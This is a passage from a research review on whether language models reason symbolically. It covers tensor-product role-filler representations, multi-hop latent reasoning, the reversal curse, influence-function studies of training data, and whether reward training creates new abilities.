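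The method represents each filler by a vector f and each role by a vector r. It binds them with the tensor product f ⊗ r, a table with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r, where each entry is the product of the two numbers. Suppose cats is (2, 1), dogs is (1, 3), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). Binding cats to subject gives a table with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and binding dogs to object gives one with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Their sum, which represents cats chasing dogs, has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). For dogs chasing cats, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the two sentences now have different representations. In each table, the first column is the vector for the animal doing the chasing, so the subject can be recovered.

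The full formula for a model's internal vector is

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The sum runs over all filler-role pairs. W turns the resulting table into a vector of the right size, possibly stretching and rotating it, and b is a constant. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves, then trained f, r, W and b to match the model's vectors as closely as possible. If replacing the model's vectors with the formula's vectors doesn't change the output, the formula's vectors contain everything about the input that the output depends on.

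They first tested the method on small networks trained to rearrange lists of letters, then applied it to seven language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. In each model, they took the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. They then gave that network vectors computed with the formula. It perfectly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", in all seven models. For lists, it did about as well as with the original vectors.

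On more complicated sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the originals. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, exact reconstruction rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's vectors combine a role-filler structure with noise, and that the formula removes the noise. The best roles for these sentences were each word's position counted from both ends, and grammatical roles fitted worse. This experiment shows only that the information is present in the vectors, because the reconstructing network was not part of the language models.

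Another experiment, on GPT-OSS alone, tested whether a model can work from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's own vectors with the formula's for the varying part of the prompt, at every token and in all 25 layers, and let the model answer. The six tasks were short sums, syllogisms, Python code, and three kinds of sentence conversion, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. This time, roles specific to each task, such as "second letter in the list called x", worked best. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

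A formula with a rich set of roles can imitate a model that uses a simpler set, so a close fit does not show exactly which roles the model uses. Editing individual parts of a representation gives more specific evidence. For example, to change the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into that of "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", researchers subtract the vector for "clever" bound to the role of subject adjective and add the vector for "clever" bound to the role of object adjective. The prompt stays the same, but the model should respond as if the word had moved.

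GPT-OSS responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit. The table shows some of the results, each from 100 trials or averaged over several sets of 100 trials.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which Python function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
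| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

When McCoy and colleagues edited only a word's own vectors, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its role worked much less well. So the later tokens also carry information about structure.

They also checked whether the edits changed a word's role or only its position. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", "popular" is the fifth word. Moving it in front of "librarian" makes it the eighth word in both, but changes its grammatical role differently in each. If the edits changed only position, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. It almost never did with these prepositional phrases. With relative clauses, a mismatched edit worked in up to 61% of cases, so position explains part of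 the effect there.

In another test, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain filler-role pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject, when fitting the formula, then checked whether it could still predict the model's vectors for them. It could do so only if the model represents a word in a new role the same way it represents other words in that role. Otherwise, the best strategy is to assign the leftover words to the leftover places at random, which succeeds 1 time in n! for n withheld pairs. During tuning with two withheld pairs, where that baseline is 50%, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms and 100% for code and all three kinds of sentence conversion, but only 43% for sums.

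The poor result for sums may be related to the narrow features that models use for addition, such as one for "6 plus 9", but the study does not establish this. In some cases, success also depended on a penalty that discouraged the formula from learning a separate vector for every pair. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 100% for the sentence conversions, but it was 8% for sums and zero for the full-stop vectors of three other models. The pairs were also new only to the formula. GPT-OSS had presumably seen most of them in training, so the test provides little evidence of how it would handle a combination it had never seen.

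### From Dallas to Austin

Both lines of work concern material in the prompt. Combining facts stored in a model's parameters is harder, because the model has to retrieve one fact before it can retrieve the next. In the best-known trace of this process, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

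The model therefore composed two stored functions instead of interpolating between them. But the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The two cities often appear together in text, so the model could partly rely on that association. We also can't infer from one successful trace how often models compose functions this way.

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested this more broadly with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which require the model to identify Stevie Wonder without naming him. For some types of question, they found signs of the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first step. Larger models were better at identifying the intermediate person but no better at using stored facts about that person. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews later studies with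 a similar result, in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but their higher layers often failed to use it.

Wang and colleagues' small transformers failed in the same way because a later layer had no copy of the second fact. As a rough illustration, suppose a model stores each fact in one randomly chosen layer. The facts for an n-step chain are then in the right order with probability 1/n!, which is 1/2 for two steps, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. Extra copies of a fact raise this probability, so facts that appear in many contexts should be easier to combine.

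In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) ruled out memorised answers by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps. They could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, they could connect an invented person's favourite programming language to what they already knew about that language. This fits the explanation from layers, since training has had far more opportunity to store a real fact in the layers where the second step needs it. Tests with invented facts can therefore underestimate how well models combine familiar ones, while tests with real facts can overestimate it if the two ends of the chain often occur together.

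Intermediate results may not appear in the expected order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used a technique that turns internal vectors into words, on questions that the models had answered correctly. In Llama 3, on four-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate result became readable only at around layer 19. On two-step questions, the final answer also came first, but by less, at layer 10.1 compared with 11.8. GPT-J showed the expected order for two steps but not for four. A model may not use every result that is readable in its vectors, so this does not prove that the models skipped the steps. But it makes it less likely that the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a general rule.

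### How many steps recent models manage

Small models have trouble with two-step reasoning even when every fact is in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), each question gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for one of the years. Models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, answered the one-step version correctly at least 99.1% of the time. On the two-step version, most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

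Larger commercial models do considerably better, even when they have to recall the facts from their parameters. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Many of the intermediate answers were numbers, which made it hard to guess the final answer from its association with the subject of the question. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. For the two newer models in the table, Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

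| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but he could not rule out that some reasoning stayed hidden.

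Counting as filler helped a great deal. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions. Counting adds no layers, so it can't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence, but the extra positions may make each retrieval more reliable.

Finding the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two-step and three-step questions correctly and got more than 75% of four-step questions right. With the tables, each step only requires matching a string and reading the entry beside it. Models were also better at adding several recalled numbers, where they can retrieve all the facts at once, than at following a chain of the same length.

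*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* puts the limit for GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five steps, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, up from two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping, or reusing the same layers, may be especially useful for this kind of hidden reasoning. That would fit Kohli and colleagues' results with small looped models, but looping remains a hypothesized cause of the improvement.

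Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the trend on a wider range of tasks, using 14 models and 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes. The length of the questions models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The tasks include mathematics and coding, so the figure doesn't measure fact-chaining alone, but it is further evidence that the limits found in 2024 were not fixed properties of language models.

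### Facts learned in one direction

An even simpler inference can fail when it depends on stored facts. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, then Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer the reverse question, a failure they called the reversal curse. When they trained models on descriptions of invented people in one order, the models did no better than chance on questions in the other order. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

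A model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can usually answer in either direction, because its attention heads can move information from either name to the question. The failure is therefore not a general inability to reverse a relation. During training, predicting B after A strengthens a mapping that starts from A but doesn't require one that starts from B. This makes "country to capital" and "capital to country" two stored functions, and a model can have one without the other. Compression gives only a weak reason to merge them, since Basareh and colleagues' small models needed careful training before reversible facts saved any space.

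Researchers have since found ways around the problem, mostly by changing the training data. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on reversed text alongside the original, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally handled reversals better when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. They narrowed the gap by having a model draw inferences from its prompt and adding these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned models could also sometimes reverse a fact when it was part of a larger body of connected knowledge. Well-known facts tend to appear in both orders in ordinary text, so most users don't notice the problem. But the remedies largely work by supplying the missing direction, so they don't show that a model that learns a fact in one order will store it in a form that works in both.

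### Representing structure and reasoning with it

A critic could accept all the evidence that models represent roles and variables and still deny that they reason logically, because a system can represent an argument's structure without drawing a valid conclusion from it. For example, a filing system can store "all gamblers are painters" and "all painters are gamblers" as separate statements without inferring anything from either.

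The syllogism results partly support this objection. GPT-OSS read two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and had to choose the first valid conclusion from a list of four. It was right 76% of the time, its lowest score on the six tasks. Giving it the formula's vectors, in which every word has a definite role, barely changed its accuracy. So a model can work from a well-structured representation of the premises and still choose the wrong conclusion about a quarter of the time.

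The formula also leaves out the inference. It adds up one contribution from each filler-role pair, so it has no term for a result that depends on several words together, such as the product of two numbers or the conclusion of a syllogism. The replaced vectors contain the inputs to the inference, and the model must work out the answer from them in later processing. McCoy and colleagues say that they studied the structure of the vectors and left the question of how networks produce and process them to future work.

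Networks have also failed to generalise in the way that such a structure seems to imply. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues offer a possible explanation, using word2vec. Its vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" form a regular pattern, but only because training adjusted each of them. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to fit the pattern. Networks might likewise develop structured representations only for the combinations in their training data.

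The objection is weaker against the three-stage mechanism, because Yang and colleagues traced both the representations and the steps that turn tokens into an answer. Changing the label changed the answer in the way the rule requires, even for random tokens that the model is unlikely to have seen together. The inference is elementary, but it depends on form. Transformers could in principle apply more complicated rules too. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and colleagues (2025) designed a programming language for writing symbolic programs that transformers could carry out. This is a theory of what transformers could do, not a finding about what trained models contain.

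The edits to GPT-OSS also count against the strongest version of the objection. When researchers swapped two numbers in the model's representation of a sum, the model usually gave the correct answer to the new sum, although the prompt still contained the old one. When they changed which function a piece of code called, the model usually carried out the other function. The later processing therefore responds to the structure and often computes the right result from it, though not always. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. It is unknown whether the deviations are just noise or whether they help the same network handle the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

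## Tracing reasoning back to training documents and weights

Circuits show how a trained model reaches an answer, but not which training documents it learned the method from. If a model retrieves stored solutions, its success on a problem should depend mostly on a few documents that contain the solution. If it has learned a procedure, many documents that use the procedure on other problems should each contribute a little. Researchers have looked for this difference in the training text and for a related one in the model's weights, the parameters that multiply its internal activity.

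### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to find out what a document taught a model is to train the model again without it, which costs a whole training run per document. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead. They approximate how the log-probability of an answer would change if a document had slightly more weight in training:

influence = a · H⁻¹d

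Here d is the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters, and a describes how the answer's log-probability responds to each parameter. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Where the curvature is high, moving a parameter far would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, so one document can't move it far.

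Suppose a model has two parameters, and the document pushes on each with a strength of 0.2. Dividing by the curvature, which is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, gives shifts of 0.2 and 0.05. If the answer's log-probability rises by 1 per unit of the first parameter and 2 per unit of the second, these shifts raise it by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which makes the answer about 1.35 times as likely.

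For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The usual method treats the layers as independent and covers only the weights of the neurons, leaving out those that determine what attention heads attend to. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models.

### Facts and procedures in five million documents

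*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The study scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from throughout training. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered the entire written solution.

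For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the researchers also counted cases where separate documents together contained all the steps.

These low figures are weak evidence unless the sample contained the answers. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, Ruis and colleagues found steps worked out in documents outside the top 500. For the slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps in total, so the low figures are informative mainly for the sums.

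Comparing questions gives better evidence for procedures. The researchers scored each of the 5 million documents for every question, then calculated how closely the scores agreed for each pair of questions. With the smaller model, the correlation between different slope questions averaged 0.32, compared with 0.06 for factual questions. As a control, they wrote questions that looked similar but needed no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

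Some of the agreement still came from superficial features. The correlation was 0.89 between two slope solutions with the same steps and layout, but 0.55 between two that differed mainly in their line breaks. Ruis and colleagues therefore counted how many of the 190 pairs within each question type had a higher correlation than every pair that combined a question of that type with a comparison question.

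| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the comparison level |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |

They concluded that superficial features mostly explain the agreement between linear-equation questions. The case for a shared procedure is strongest for slopes, where the documents also support it. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points.

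Code in general was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents, but this is weaker evidence that code teaches reasoning, because code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions less likely and among the influential documents for the control questions. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* reports controlled experiments in which code data improved programming but had a limited effect on reasoning, although a core subset of the data helped with mathematics.

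Changing the training data is a more direct test of whether procedures carry over to other material. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that models did better on two benchmarks of commonsense reasoning when they were trained on the output of simple algorithms before ordinary text. In one of its tests, early training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a task that requires retrieving an item from the context. Brackets contain no facts about the world, so the model must have gained something more general. But *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that the skills that improve depend on the kind of procedural data.

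### How reliable the scores are

Ruis and colleagues checked influence functions by retraining, but only on the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which involved arithmetic. Removing the 2,000 most influential examples reduced accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random, so the influence scores had identified examples that mattered. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in several recent studies of language models, influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

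Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the scores on pretraining itself, using models small enough to train twice. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or stated a certain fact, and retrained. For the questions that only the original model got right, they checked whether the sentences scored as most influential for its answers came from the removed set. Up to 86% of the top ten did for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the others were indirectly relevant to reflexives. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

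Facts were harder to trace. In the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and most mentioned only one. Influence functions can evidently miss a document that states the answer, so the missing answers in the study by Ruis and colleagues don't prove that their models never retrieved an answer.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts and rules, whose sources are known exactly, and found that redundancy in the training data makes attribution less accurate. A product such as 3 × 7 = 21 appears in a vast number of documents, so giving one of them more weight would hardly change the model, even if it had memorised the product from all of them together. We would therefore expect each document to have little influence whether the model had learned a widely taught procedure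 or memorised a very common answer.

For the questions that both Cohere models answered, the two models' scores for the same documents were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The models may have learned the same procedure from different documents, or much of each individual score may be noise. Within one model, scores for different slope questions agree too strongly to be only noise, but a high score isn't enough to show that a particular document was the source of an answer.

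### Searching for the words themselves

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for a model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens. In a few seconds, it finds long passages of an answer that occur word for word in the data. In one example, a model correctly solved an AIME competition problem, and the tool found one line of the solution in the data used after pretraining. That line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10.

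This shows that the calculation was in the training data, but a textbook formula with small numbers will appear in many places, and one matching line doesn't mean that the whole solution was there. The tool's developers also warn that a match is not evidence that the matching document caused the output. The absence of a match is also inconclusive. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a changed quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy from an exact search. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead, so a paraphrase in the training data also counts against novelty.

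Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, used word frequencies to look for memorisation inside chains of thought. For each token in a reasoning step, they took OLMo 2's 20 most likely candidates and checked whether the more likely ones also followed the preceding words more often in the training corpus. They call a strong match local memorisation. In one case, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the corpus.

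They also measured how closely the candidates matched words that often occur alongside the question or earlier parts of the answer. Local memorisation was the strongest of the three influences for up to 67% of wrong tokens. This qualifies the results on slopes, because it suggests that a model can follow a general procedure and still slip into a common phrase partway through. The 67% figure is limited evidence for this, though, because one of the three influences must be strongest for every token, and a good language model should usually prefer common phrases. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on problems with rarer numbers or formats.

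### Removing weights that few inputs share

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the difference between recitation and reasoning in the weights, using the same notion of curvature as influence functions. A memorised passage typically depends on precise settings of the weights, so the loss on that passage rises sharply (has high curvature) when the weights change in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so when curvature is averaged over a lot of text, it is highest in the directions that many inputs share. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one input in 10,000 and zero for the rest averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every input averages 1.

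Merullo and colleagues rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one pattern from the incoming activity and writes one pattern to the output. The curvature of the loss along a component is approximately λμ, where μ measures the average strength of the incoming pattern and λ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. If λ can be 5 or 1 and μ can be 4 or 1, the four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. In this example, only the first would remain, because 20 is more than 60% of 30.

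They edited neuron weights in three of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards, it could continue 3.4% of passages that the researchers had not used to tune the edit. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
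| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit did some general damage, raising the model's loss on ordinary text by about a quarter of a bit per token. But that would not explain why recitation nearly disappeared while logical tasks were almost unaffected. These tasks included evaluating Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" using "and", "or" and "not", and working with an invented language whose rules were in the prompt.

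Accuracy on the most common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. So "stored function" may cover a range of mappings, from those that rely on widely shared weights to those that depend on weights few other inputs use.

A simpler possible explanation for the good results on logic is that the edit did not change the attention heads. The symbolic mechanism that Yang and colleagues found consists of attention heads, so a model might still do logical tasks that rely on such heads after losing many neuron weights. Influence functions have a similar limitation, so neither method can show how much of a procedure a model stores in its neurons and how much in its attention.

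### A procedure and its calculations

The two studies seem to disagree about arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues group it with reasoning, while Merullo and colleagues found it more fragile than recalling facts. One of the edited model's mistakes suggests how both could be right. Asked to add up the sheep in three cities, it wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

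The influence scores cover whole solutions, and most of the tokens in a solution describe the method. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the particular numbers had little effect on the correlations. So a model may learn the sequence of steps from many documents and store it in widely shared weights, but use more specialised weights for each calculation. These specialised weights might store memorised sums, form the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, or implement a precise algorithm that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results.

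Together, the studies make it likely that models learn at least some procedures from many documents and can partly keep them after losing the ability to recite memorized text. Influence scores don't show whether a model applies a procedure validly, because they measure how much a training document raised the probability of a text, whether the text is right or wrong. If many documents taught the same mistaken method, problems that called for it would probably have similar influential documents too.

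The edited model's scores on logical tasks have a similar weakness, because a model can reach a correct answer through wrong steps. Merullo and colleagues give an example of what they call improved Boolean reasoning, in which the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered "True", and the edited one correctly answered "False". But the edited model applied "or" before "and", against the order of operations it had just stated, and then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true when it is false. Its final answer was correct only because anything combined with "and False" is false.

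## Comparing models before and after training with rewards

The two studies by Ruis and Merullo and their colleagues concerned what models learn from text. Reasoning models also go through reward training, in which they attempt problems and software scores their answers. Chollet suggested in 2024 that OpenAI's o-series had gained the ability to recombine stored functions. Reward training might produce this ability, or it might only make models use existing operations more often, or it might go further and create new ones. To find out, researchers compare a model before reward training (the base model) with the same model afterwards.

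In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to one question, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The method then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

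### Giving the base model more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from before and after training answer each problem many times, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that it solves the problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

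The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Reward training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. On average, it solves 5% of them on the first attempt, and it almost certainly solves all ten within 256 attempts at each. If training raises the chance to 50% on eight problems but lowers it to zero on the other two, the model solves an average of 40% on the first attempt but can never solve more than 80%.

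Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. It did the same on five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Programming tests are hard to pass by guessing.

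Researchers have concluded that reward training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the share of problems solved, however many attempts the model had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the conclusion about reward training for a smaller model. Reward training corrected that model's answers to 29 GSM8K problems, all of which the base model could solve within 64 attempts. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

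### What counts as a new ability

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. But a language model gives every token some probability, so it could eventually produce any solution unless the software excludes unlikely tokens. A practical test therefore has to limit the number of attempts, and whether an ability counts as new can depend on whether that limit is 256 or a million.

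Improving single steps can also make a long solution much more likely to succeed. If a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training produces new abilities this way, by improving steps the model can already do. The greater reliability is a gain in logic-like behaviour, even if no step is new.

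Other replies dispute what the falling scores at 256 attempts mean. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being so, which hid the gains in the total. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight sampled attempts raised the share solved within 256 attempts above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found that most of the benefit of one improved method came from retaining the ability to solve problems the base model could sometimes solve.

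Longer training is another possible answer. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reward training lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. In *Frontier Learning* (2026), software kept generating problems at the limit of the model's ability. Performance continued to improve after other methods had levelled off, reaching 71.8 against 33.3 on one task. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, longer training on a fixed set of problems reduced the number solved within 256 attempts. So the choice of problems seems to matter as well as the length of training.

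### Combining functions with invented names

A model's training text may already contain solutions like the ones it learns to produce. To avoid this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions with meaningless names such as "func_16" for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Each function changes a string of letters, for example by removing vowels or sorting the characters.

The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B individual functions. The model saw a function's definition and worked out its result for a given string. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and trained the model on what remained, so that it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only the names, in problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), and received a reward if its final string was correct. They trained it on combinations of some functions and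 tested it on combinations of the others, which it had learned separately but never practised combining.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rewards on two-function problems | 64% | About 30% |
| Supervised training on two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The model rewarded on two-function problems also solved about 15% of four-function problems, up from 1%. The base model did not catch up on the harder combinations when given more attempts. With five functions, a model rewarded on a mixture of one- and two-function problems led the base model by 4 percentage points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed new skills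 because they used problems that base models could already solve.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Rewards on string combinations, with none on Countdown, raised the model's accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model without earlier training on simple Countdown puzzles failed completely. The rewarded model therefore seems to have learned something about combining steps that did not depend on the particular functions.

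It is less certain that this ability was new. Llama's original training data presumably included many nested function calls in computer code. The first stage then trained it only on single functions, and afterwards more than half of its answers to three-function problems did not account for the combination. The rewards may have restored a habit that this narrow training had suppressed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) makes the related objection that patterns from a large model's original training are hard to rule out.

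The model also did not combine functions perfectly. If it had applied each function correctly 90% of the time and always chained them properly, it would have solved 73% of three-function problems instead of about 30%. Most of its remaining mistakes were in applying single functions, perhaps because the intermediate strings were longer or stranger than those it had practised on.

### Why rewards sometimes fail to teach combination

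Several studies have found that training models on single skills is not enough to teach them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reward training but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

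Rewarding combinations doesn't always work either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each result fed into the next. After supervised training on two-part examples, reward training extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reward training had no effect, even though the models could do each part. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that reward training alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%.

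A likely explanation is that the models need occasional successes to learn from. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, only about 1 group in 600 does. Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-function problems, which their base model could sometimes solve, whereas chains of three or more parts may give a model no successes. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reached a similar conclusion with three small models. Some could carry out every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice with combinations was enough for them to start improving with rewards.

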